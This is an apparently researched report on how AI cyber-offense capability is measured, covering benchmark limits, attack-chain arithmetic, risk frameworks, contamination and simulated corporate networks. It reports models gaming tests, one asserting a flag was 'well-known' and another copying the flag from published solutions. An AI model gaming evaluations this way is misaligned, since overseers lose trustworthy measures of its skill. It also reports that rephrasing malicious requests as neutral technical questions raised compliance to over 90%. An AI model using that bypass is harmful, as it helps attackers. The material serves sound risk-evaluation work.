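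A cyber range without defenders makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while a cap on tokens makes it look less dangerous. Nobody has measured both effects for the same model and the same attackers, so there is no basis for assuming that these errors cancel out.

### Attackers' access and choices

A developer may test a model that only its own staff and a few approved customers can use. When Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, their test scores stayed the same, but attackers could no longer reach them through Anthropic. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, people can copy and redistribute them, so the developer can't effectively withdraw the model if the risk estimate turns out to be too low.

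Safeguards also limit access, but a careless test can make them look stronger than they are. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only 8% of the openly criminal requests in an existing test set, but with 93% of requests for help with individual steps of an attack when these were phrased neutrally, as ordinary technical questions. It is difficult to make a model refuse such requests without also refusing honest system administrators, who may ask the same questions.

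Attackers may also ignore a capability they could easily get. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite adversarial examples, which are images altered by tiny calculated amounts so that a computer misidentifies them. The 2013 paper that introduced the idea has more than 18,000 citations, and researchers have shown that such images might fool self-driving cars. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda knew of no documented case in which criminals had used the mathematical technique to cause harm. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask.

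By contrast, AI developers increasingly report that attackers, including some with links to states, use their language models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It is less clear how much difference this makes, because the evidence comes mainly from incident reports, which rarely show whether AI caused an increase in attacks.

### Bottlenecks and the arithmetic of a chain

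Whether better performance at one step matters depends on the other steps. Take an attack with five independent steps that succeed 90%, 80%, 50%, 90% and 10% of the time. The chance that all five succeed is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0324, or about 3.2%

The table shows what happens when an AI system improves some of the steps.

| Change | Chance that the attack succeeds | Compared with the original |
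|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2% | 1 |
| Third step rises from 50% to 100% | 6.5% | 2 times |
| Last step rises from 10% to 50% | 16.2% | 5 times |
| First four steps all rise to 100% | 10% | 3.1 times |

A test would show a gain of 50 percentage points if the success rate on the third step rose from 50% to 100%, and a gain of only 40 if the rate on the last step rose from 10% to 50%. The smaller gain would add far more to the danger, because the increase depends on the ratio of the new success rate to the old one, which is five for the last step and two for the third. Once the last step reaches 50%, it is no harder than the third, so the bottleneck can move as models improve.

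Multiplying separately measured success rates in this way is correct only if the steps are independent, and they often aren't, partly because targets differ. Suppose half of all companies are careless about security and half are careful, and each of two steps works 90% of the time at the careless companies and 10% of the time at the careful ones. Each step works 50% of the time on average, so multiplication gives 25%. But both steps work 41% of the time, because the companies where the first step works are mostly the ones where the second works too.

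Detection has the opposite effect. If a clumsy third step alerts the security team, the last step becomes harder than it was when evaluators tested it alone. Multiplying the separate scores then overstates the attacker's chances.

Attackers may also have more than one way past an obstacle. Suppose the hard last step is to break into a server, and the gang can try both a software flaw, which works 10% of the time, and a stolen password, which works 40% of the time. The chance that at least one works is 46%. If AI raises the success rate for the flaw to 50%, the combined chance rises to 70%. The whole attack is then about one and a half times as likely to succeed, rather than five times.

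Researchers have to study attacks rather than models to find out where the bottlenecks are. Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* examined more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven typical kinds of attack to search for bottlenecks. It argues that AI is dangerous mainly when it greatly reduces the resources needed for a demanding phase of an attack, so a test should compare the resources that phase requires with and without the model. It found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and often neglected reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access. Such tests would have made a model that was bad at exploits but good at the neglected phases look safer than it was.

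### Defenders and damage

A model that finds flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's maintainers. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the American think tank CSIS, reports that AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. If maintainers get a model first and fix what it finds, a high score at finding flaws will overstate the risk to that software. But patches only protect people who install them, and a small company with no security staff may take months to do so.

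AI can also speed up the response to an attack. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours rather than days. A faster response limits the damage from a slow intrusion, but it may still come too late if the attacker needs only an hour.

The last assumption is about how much harm an attack causes. A gang may encrypt every file at a company that has good backups and receive nothing, so an analyst who assumed an average ransom would overestimate the harm. Assuming that each attack has one victim can lead to a much larger underestimate. NotPetya, a destructive program released in Ukraine in 2017, spread to companies around the world.

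### From a score to a judgement of risk

In a 2025 paper, Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose a framework for assessing the risk itself. The analyst first names a hazard, meaning one specific way to misuse a model, and then estimates how often attackers would misuse it in that way (frequency) and how much damage this would do (impact). A benchmark score informs only part of the frequency estimate.

The rest of the frequency estimate depends on whether attackers would adopt the tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four reasons they might: it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, needs little expertise, or helps them get past defences. Impact depends on how capable and destructive the likely users are, whether the tool makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who could not have attacked before.

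Reports of phishing did not noticeably rise in 2023, although by these criteria criminals should have rushed to use language models for it, since the models were cheap, easy to use and wrote fluently. Adoption may have been slow, there may have been a bottleneck elsewhere, or researchers may have measured the wrong skill. The security researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammers waste less time on the rest. If he is right, a test of how convincing a model's emails are measures a quality that those scammers don't want.

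In their full example, the two researchers tested the chat assistant as an attacker's helper, using the 100 requests mentioned earlier. Each request drew on techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue and concerned a small task, such as finding the bug in a piece of code. Every request had two versions, one that stated the malicious purpose and one that hid it in a detailed technical question. They ran the test five times on three leading models of 2024. When the purpose was stated, the models complied with 64% to 81% of requests. When it was hidden, the results were as follows:

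| Model | Complied | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the danger as moderate, though these figures alone might suggest it was high. Many kinds of attackers, including state groups, would find such a helper attractive. But it offered only modest gains in speed and learning, did not let anyone attack far more victims, and was not enough for a complete novice to carry out a whole attack.

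The rating is less well supported than the percentages because the paper has no rule for combining the seven factors. Another analyst could accept every finding and still call the risk low or high. None of the test requests dealt with getting into a network or moving between machines, and the grading relied partly on whether an answer contained certain words. The researchers call the results preliminary.

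The "moderate" rating is now out of date by the paper's own criteria. The paper describes AI agents as tools that often take immense skill to set up, but RAND reports that novices can now solve hard puzzles with an ordinary agent. By May 2026 the strongest models AISI tested succeeded nearly every time on its longest narrow tasks, and AI-assisted intrusions are now on record. Lukošiūtė and Swanda said they would worry more if a freely downloadable model became much more accurate, or if someone automated the work that follows a break-in. Both developments look close now that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has finished a 32-step simulated network once in ten attempts.

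Their main argument has held up better. When the best models pass nearly every puzzle, their scores are too close to tell them apart, and most of the remaining uncertainty about risk is about what attackers choose to do, how well defences work and how much damage attacks cause.

### The case for relying on capability tests

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory argued that carefully chosen capture-the-flag puzzles effectively approximate a model's potential for real attacks. It said that good puzzles can contain real, publicly known flaws, so solving them takes the same work as exploiting those flaws elsewhere. It added that although one puzzle usually isolates one skill, a well-designed series can imitate the stages of a longer attack.

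These reasons are strongest for attacks that reuse known flaws against neglected systems, because the test puzzle and the real target may hardly differ, and both may be unmonitored. The reasons don't show whether attackers have the model or would choose to use it.

The laboratory then went further than its argument supports by giving each model a safety score of one minus the share of Cybench puzzles it solved. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 25%, scored 0.75. The laboratory reported that more capable models were less safe and suggested a possible inherent trade-off between capability and safety. But with safety defined this way, the finding mostly means that models that are better at other tasks also solve more puzzles. The laboratory also gave each model only one run of at most 30 messages per puzzle, so the test probably understated what the models could do.

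The same publication criticises tests that cover separate stages of an attack and leave out defences, calling the result "toy attacks". Its tests of attacks that a model carries out alone therefore include several machines and working firewalls. In a later edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) still use puzzles to measure how much a model helps a human attacker and full attacks to measure what it can do by itself. This division is odd, since a puzzle that a model solves alone provides no direct evidence about how much it helps a person. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes the narrower and easier to defend claim that such tests are invaluable for judging particular elements of a risk threshold, such as whether a model can devise attacks that a skilled human attacker would recognise as effective.

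A better argument for acting on capability is that by the time harm shows up in crime statistics, people have already been hurt, and if the developer has published the model's parameters, nobody can take them back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda state the objection to their own position fairly: nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threats, and a small change in technology could suddenly make an impractical attack practical, so broad testing would work as an early warning. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise calls measuring offensive capability the essential first step towards understanding the risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda reply that researchers have limited time and still have to decide which capabilities to study first.

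Waiting for a proper risk estimate also poses a practical difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum says that companies mostly use capability thresholds, levels of capability at which they will act, because limits on risk itself are hard to apply reliably. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit on risk because it would have implied a precision that nobody could deliver. Numerical risk models have developed since then.

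The argument about timing justifies using a score as a trigger for precautions, because a trigger only has to be early enough and doesn't have to predict how much money criminals will steal. But false alarms also do harm, since restricting a model keeps it from people who would use it to fix flaws. To decide how much restriction is worthwhile, a government or developer still needs to estimate the harm the restriction would prevent.

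Scores are most informative when they are low. If a model fails even an easy version of a task, and evaluators have tried hard to get its best performance, they don't need to know whether criminals would use it for that task. HonestCyberEval is easier than a real attack because it shows models which lines of code are faulty, but *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that failing it is still informative. A low score supports concluding that risk is low only for the kinds of help the test covers, because a model that can't find flaws may still help a gang send more emails. Developers of the strongest models can seldom argue from low scores, because those models now pass most of the easy tests.

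### Questions an evaluation should answer

For models that pass, evaluators have to say what the success would change for a particular attacker. CSIS describes this with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a certain harm becomes feasible, and the ladder is everything the attacker can use to reach it, including money, skill, equipment and contacts. Most attackers already have part of the ladder, and a model may add some of the missing rungs. CSIS wants evaluations to answer six questions, which in slightly simplified form are:

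- What is the harmful outcome, and at what point does it become feasible?
- Who is the attacker, and what does that attacker already have?
- Which bottleneck does the model remove or weaken?
- How does this change the speed, scale, reliability or concealment of the attack, or the expertise it requires?
- What human work and physical obstacles remain?
- Could the same capability also strengthen the defence?

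The analyst who predicted more ransomware from a puzzle score of 80% could answer very few of these questions. The outcome would be a paid ransom, which requires more steps than capturing a flag. An established gang may already have servers, stolen passwords and negotiators, so the model might save it some labour without removing a bottleneck. A newcomer without these could gain more technical skill from the same model and still have no way to collect the money.

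The six questions don't cover whether the attacker would choose to use the model, so an evaluator who answers them all would still need evidence about adoption. The evaluator would also have to report how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed, because CSIS treats the effects of prompts, tools and time separately, as limitations that evaluators should disclose.

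## Evidence from isolated hacking tasks

Most published figures on AI cyber capability come from isolated tasks, in which a model works on one puzzle, program or flaw at a time and nobody defends the target. These tasks are cheap to run and mostly easy to score, so evaluators have used them for years, and the results form the longest record of how models have improved. Evaluators can also use them to check directly the first two linking assumptions, that a task tests the skill it is meant to test and that the test brought out what the model can do.

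### What counts as success

In a question set, the model answers questions about security, and each right answer counts as a success. This tests knowledge, which is a poor measure of skill. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a model's security knowledge doesn't translate into an ability to attack or defend. The finding comes from CAIBench, a collection of more than 10,000 security tasks of several kinds.

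Capture-the-flag suites test skill more directly, because the model has to retrieve a hidden string. An early suite, InterCode-CTF, has 100 tasks from a competition for beginners, and GPT-4 solved 40 of them. Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional competitions, according to AI 2027's *Security Forecast*. It measures each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the original competition.

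Other tests use known flaws in real software. CyberGym contains 1,507 of them, from 188 projects. A model succeeds there mainly by writing an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the program (Lee and Brumley, 2026, *ExploitBench*). CVE-Bench requires the model to exploit publicly catalogued flaws in web applications, and the best agents in the original study did so on up to 13% of tasks. BountyBench covers 40 flaws in web applications for which companies offered bounties. It has separate pass-or-fail tasks for detecting, exploiting and repairing a flaw, so it also measures some defensive skill. Risk modellers have used both BountyBench and Cybench to estimate harm.

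Crashing a program falls far short of controlling it, and ExploitBench, built by Lee and Brumley, measures a model's progress from one to the other. Anthropic points out that a proof of concept, which is what models usually produce in tests like CyberGym, shows only that a bug is reproducible or reachable, not that an attacker could do harm with it. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. The model receives a short description of the flaw and the developers' fix, and has 300 turns to write an exploit. Each turn consists of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. The model can earn 16 flags, grouped in five tiers.

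The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each of four models reached each stage in at least one of three attempts, as of May 2026. The sandbox confines an attacker who has taken over part of V8. The last two rows are both in the top tier.

| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
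| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 5 |
| Gained some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| Got past the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran code of its own | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the test had ended once a model triggered the flaw, GPT-5.5 would have looked about three quarters as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But at the stage that matters to an attacker, GPT-5.5 scored zero and Mythos Preview scored 18.

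The scoring is also unusually hard to cheat. For most of the higher stages, the grading software creates new random values for every check, and the model earns credit only if its exploit reads or changes them correctly in all three rounds. But ExploitBench provides little evidence about finding flaws, because the model always starts with a known flaw and its fix. It also provides no evidence about software other than V8, the only software it tests.

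### The rise in scores

When Cybench appeared in August 2024, the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of the tasks without hints. No model solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the best models of early 2024 could barely complete its beginner-level puzzles, and that no model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on the expert-level tasks 73% of the time. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber had reached 85.6% on CyberGym, a vulnerability benchmark, by June 2026.

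ExploitBench was hard enough to measure further progress for about four months. In May 2026, Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models on its 41 flaws. Only GPT-5.5, working inside OpenAI's own coding tool, managed to run its own code, and it did so on just one flaw. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 100% for the new model, compared with 78.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

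A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can still show that a cheaper or freely downloadable model has caught up, but it can't rank the best models or show whether the next one is better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found only small differences between Astra and Sol on short, single tasks, many of which both models already did well. On Irregular's long scenarios, though, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%.

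OpenAI had another reason to distrust the perfect score. The 41 flaws were public, so they, or exploits for them, might have been in Astra's training data, a problem called contamination. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a replacement test built from 20 serious V8 flaws made public more recently, between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it. Sol scored 5.5% with the benchmark's limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% in a run where it hit fewer limits. Astra's score was 1.3 times Sol's on the old test and about three to seven times Sol's on the new one.

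Contamination may not explain all of Astra's drop from 100% to 39%, because the newer flaws may also be harder. OpenAI notes that some of them may not allow an attacker to run code, so the highest possible score is unknown. Memory may have helped Astra with the old flaws, but during the test it also found and used two zero-days, which it can't have memorised from published reports.

The best estimate of contamination in capture-the-flag puzzles comes from CTFusion, cited by Milner and colleagues. Agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of puzzles but only 6.3% of those in live competitions, where no solutions existed yet. The live puzzles may also have been harder, in which case the gap is an upper limit on the effect of contamination. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of its flags came from published solutions. Because of contamination, some older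 models' Cybench scores are lower in a chart reproduced by Irregular than when they were first reported.

### Time horizons for hacking tasks

Researchers have tried to avoid the ceiling at 100% by measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take humans. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) gave the first estimates for hacking, using a method that the research organisation METR had developed for programming tasks. Peters later formed Lyptus Research, which published a larger study in 2026. The table gives the main estimates of how long the horizon takes to double.

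| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, models since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026, models since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |

Over two years, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold.

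The weakest part of the method is the data on how long the tasks take humans. Peters used five existing test sets, with tasks that would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours, and relied mainly on Cybench's times to estimate the others. A reader objected that Cybench's times are those of the fastest team in a competition, and that a typical expert would need longer. Peters agreed and thought this could be a significant reason the horizons were so short. Lyptus worked with ten professional security experts, and AISI used both measured and estimated times.

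Errors of this kind affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. Peters found that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes. Less than a year later, Lyptus put it at roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder. That is a thirtyfold increase, but a horizon that doubles every five months grows only about fivefold in a full year. Most of the jump therefore probably reflects differences between the two studies in tasks, human completion times and token budgets.

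The doubling time is safer because it depends on the ratio between two horizons. If a horizon rises from h₁ to h₂ in m months, then

doubling time = m × ln 2 / ln(h₂/h₁)

If every human time in a study is half what it should be, both horizons are halved too, so their ratio and the doubling time don't change. But the doubling time will be wrong if the error is larger for long tasks. Suppose a horizon seems to rise from 15 minutes to two hours in 14 months, which is three doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If experts overestimated the time the long tasks take by a factor of two, the horizon actually rose to one hour, and the doubling time was seven months.

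This is a concern for AISI's figure because the study has only six tasks of eight hours or more and few measurements of how long those tasks take people. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. That range doesn't account for errors in the human times or in the choice of tasks, so the true uncertainty is wider. METR's data on software tasks offer some outside support, since they imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period.

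The newest models in these studies are above the trend lines. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* reports this for the two leading models in Lyptus's study, and AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of its earlier trends. AISI can't say by how much, because the two models rarely failed. Even with a 2.5-million-token limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. AISI leaves open whether progress has sped up again or these two models are exceptions, and it needs longer tasks to find out.

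### How models get the flag

All these scores measure the intended skill only if models use that skill to pass the tasks. In August 2026, Milner and colleagues checked whether models do so in capture-the-flag puzzles. They collected logs of 1,435 attempts by six leading models at 240 puzzles from four suites, and traced how the models obtained the 1,056 flags they retrieved. Two language models from different companies labelled every step. A solution counted as genuine if the log showed a real attack on the target before the flag first appeared.

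By this standard, 72.9% of the flags were genuine. The model had worked out another 10.9% by reasoning, and human reviewers accepted the derivations. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. Security researchers who judged 92 cases again without seeing the labels agreed with 93.5% of the genuine verdicts and 86.7% of the verdicts that no attack occurred, so these shares are approximate.

The results depended heavily on the suite. The table gives the median across the six models.

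| Suite | Attempts that retrieved a flag | Flags with a demonstrated attack |
|---|---|---|
| CTFTiny | 86% | 86% |
| Hack The Box | 87% | 81% |
| InterCode-CTF | 79% | 64% |
| Cybench | 36% | 62% |

Developers often use Cybench to judge how dangerous a model is. It had the lowest solution rate but also the largest share of unsupported flags (31%), so hard tasks can still have easy workarounds.

Counting only demonstrated attacks lowered every model's score by a similar amount, between 17 and 23 points. This still changed the order of the models, because many of their scores were close together. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. Small leads in published tables of such scores are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

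In 151 of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed somewhere the model could read it. Only 17 flags came from memory or an outside source. A real intruder would also read an exposed password, so most of these models behaved reasonably, but the puzzle then tested whether they looked in the right place rather than whether they could break in. The low count of 17 doesn't rule out wider contamination, because a model that remembers the method from a published solution and then carries it out leaves a log that looks genuine.

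Two of the logs show how a faulty task produces a misleading score. In one, DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, wrote that the puzzle was "well-known" and gave the flag anyway. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target website, so it copied the flag from the organisers' solution, which it found online. If either model had given up, it would have scored zero, which would have been just as uninformative about its skill.

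Evaluators can't easily find unsupported solutions. Milner and colleagues ran a keyword search on the command that first produced the flag, and it marked 28% of the genuine solutions and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspect. They could tell the two apart only by the order of events in the whole log.

Sometimes a model gets around a hacking task in a way that itself takes hacking skill. ExploitGym gives models 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux operating system. jixiaxue 知识库's *衡量大语言模型开发漏洞利用的能力* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's results, reports that Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the intended flaw for only 157. If it captured the other 69 by exploiting different flaws, 157 is the right measure of its skill at exploiting a given flaw, while 226 is closer to what an attacker would care about.

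### Whether a run reaches the tested skill

Failures can also mislead, because a model may fail before it reaches the part of the task that tests the intended skill. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond End-to-End Success* with a task meant to test whether a model can remember something and use it later. The model explores a few connected services, finds a value, completes a series of other steps, and then has to use the value to finish.

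Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 5 of 15 runs, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro finished all 15. In nine of its ten failed runs, Flash never found the value, so those failures are not evidence of poor memory. It finished five of the six runs in which it did find the value.

Flash appeared from the logs to be trying to connect to some services in the wrong way. To test this explanation, the researchers reran the task in matched pairs, giving the model a hint about how to connect in one run and an irrelevant message of the same length in the other. Flash found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% of runs with the irrelevant message. Only the run with the hint succeeded in 29 pairs, and only the run with the irrelevant message succeeded in three, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

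They then repeated the experiment, unchanged, with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The newer model found the value in 98.9% of runs with the irrelevant message, but in 79.1% with the hint. After finding the value, it finished the task 36% of the time, compared with 98% for the older model. The study doesn't establish why, but the settings carried over from the older model, such as a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, may have suited the newer one badly.

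This complicates any trend line drawn through successive models. The same task measured mainly exploration in one model and mainly the later steps in the next, but a chart would show only a success rate for each. The finding comes from two small, fast models and a task designed for diagnosis, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. A version of the problem also appeared in another task, which was designed to compare how models respond when an unclear result happens twice. In 20 runs, no model reached the second unclear result.

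### Budgets, tools and the choice of model

The second assumption, that the test brought out what the model can do, fails most often because evaluators stop the test too early. When Lyptus raised only the token budget, from two million to ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, The Decoder reports. That is a larger increase than Lyptus's trend predicts for nine months of progress.

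The type of budget an evaluator sets also affects comparisons between models. A limit on money penalises models with high prices, and a limit on time penalises those whose provider is slow that day. Lee and Brumley limited turns for this reason. They note that under ExploitGym's original two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. Sol's improvement from 5.5% to 11.5% suggests that turn limits also bias comparisons, because some models do more in a turn than others.

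Encouragement has less predictable effects. In a second set of runs on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's software sent the model reminders, for instance to submit what it had or to keep going when it stopped early. With these reminders, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. So no single procedure is best for every model. But the reminders did not come close to closing the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which suggests that differences between the models account for most of it.

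Evaluators can also underestimate AI by leaving out the best models. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten puzzles of low to moderate difficulty, with partial credit for intermediate steps. The best model completed 35% of the steps on average, and the study concludes that "current agents remain limited". But it excluded every model that cost more than $5 per million tokens read or $10 per million written, a limit that would exclude GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 and $50. The result is useful for judging cheap models in early 2026, but it is weak evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do.

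A spending limit may also partly explain why leading models retrieved only 36% of Cybench's flags in Milner and colleagues' study. The researchers ended each attempt after $3 of use. By comparison, Lee and Brumley spent an average of $204 per attempt on Mythos Preview.

### Comparisons that isolated tasks support

These tests are most useful for comparing models under the same conditions. If the human times are wrong or the budget is too small, the error often affects all the models similarly, so a large difference between them remains. AISI uses its isolated tasks, together with simulated networks, to measure how far freely downloadable models trail the leading closed ones. The lag was six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, and AISI has since found a shorter one. This comparison is more useful than any single score to a government estimating how long defenders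 have before a capability spreads.

However, a ranking holds only for the skill tested. On CyberGym, which mostly rewards crashing a program, GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and the later Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. These close scores seem to support the sceptics described in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. But the ExploitBench results from May show that two models can differ widely in what they do after the crash.

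The upward trend is well established because it appears in tests of puzzles, known flaws and exploit writing, and several independent groups have found it. Its exact speed is much less certain, and the tests are running out of hard tasks that the best models fail.

The most obvious skill that isolated tasks leave out is choosing where to attack. In almost all of them, the evaluator has already picked the target and made sure that it has a flaw. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) put 40 vulnerable web services on one machine and did not tell the models what the services were or what was wrong with them. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro, retrieved 11 correct flags. DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved eight, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 retrieved seven each. Four of the six worked through all 40 services within the budget, so most of the missing flags were on services that the models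 had examined without success.

The experiment can't show that models struggle when they have to choose among targets. The researchers did not report how the same models did on the same 40 puzzles one at a time, so the puzzles may simply have been hard. Their software also sent a separate team of agents, with its own budget, to each service, which removed much of the need to choose. The models were also older than those at the top of the other tests.

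Even a better version of this experiment would end once the flag was found. AISI likewise notes that its expert-level puzzles test specific skills in isolation, whereas a real attack can require dozens of connected steps across several machines and take human experts days or weeks.

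## Evidence from simulated networks

Small chances of failure add up over dozens of connected steps. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes a 32-step attack only 19% of the time (0.95^32 ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it finishes 72% of the time. Two models with similar scores on separate puzzles can therefore differ widely in how often they complete an attack. An agent can usually go back and try again, but only if it detects the mistake and has kept track of what it found earlier, so cyber ranges test error recovery and memory along with skill at each step.

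Evaluators also needed harder tests. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites a score of 93% for Claude Opus 4.6 on Cybench with one attempt per puzzle, which leaves little room to measure more capable models. AISI began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat window, then moved to puzzles and later to ranges as each kind of test became too easy.

### How evaluators build and score a range

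The builders of a range set up a network of virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on real ones. They install ordinary software, create accounts for imaginary staff and store data worth stealing. In most ranges they also leave a chain of weaknesses that leads to the data. The model controls one machine, which is connected to this network and has the tools that professional security testers use. The model's scaffold passes each command to the machine and returns the output, and the model decides what to try next.

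The best-known range is The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, where the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a 32-step attack grouped into nine milestones, which include stealing passwords, moving between machines and working out what an unfamiliar program does. A run can use up to 100 million tokens, far more than a model can take in at once, so the scaffold condenses the earlier work. If the condensed version leaves out a password the model found hours before, the model may have to find it again.

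In some ranges, evaluators count the numbered steps that the model completes. In others, they put a flag on each machine and report the share that the model retrieves, or they count the machines that it fully controls. Counting steps shows where models get stuck, but it works only when the builders know the route in advance. That means a route certainly exists, which is not guaranteed for an attacker who chooses a real company.

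### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Before April 2026, no publicly released model had finished the 20-hour attack in The Last Ones. That month AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished it in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The three complete runs took 32 steps each, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, two more than Opus 4.6. Most of the difference between the two models' averages therefore came from the three complete runs.

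AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten attempts. Epoch AI explains that the name covered two versions of the model, an early one that Anthropic had saved during development and a much stronger one that it gave to selected partners in April. The sceptics who rated GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview were looking at results for the early version, which GPT-5.5 matched on The Last Ones, finishing it in three of ten attempts.

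AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck among the range's office computers. The newer version completed the range in three of ten attempts, so the first failure was a poor guide to whether AI could attack industrial equipment.

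The newer version may have succeeded because it was better with industrial equipment, or only because it was better at getting through the office network to reach it. Evaluators could find out which by starting some runs at the edge of the industrial system. The number of steps is also a poor way to compare ranges, because models finished the 32-step attack before Cooling Tower's seven-step one.

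### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted route through it, so the models had to find their own.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range, which AISI built with SpecterOps, an American security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security architecture. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and protective software runs on them automatically. The model began on a machine attached to the network, without a login. It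 had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator in the research part, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. AISI gave it that goal and no other guidance.

| Model | Completed the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 runs that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No runs | | |

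An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

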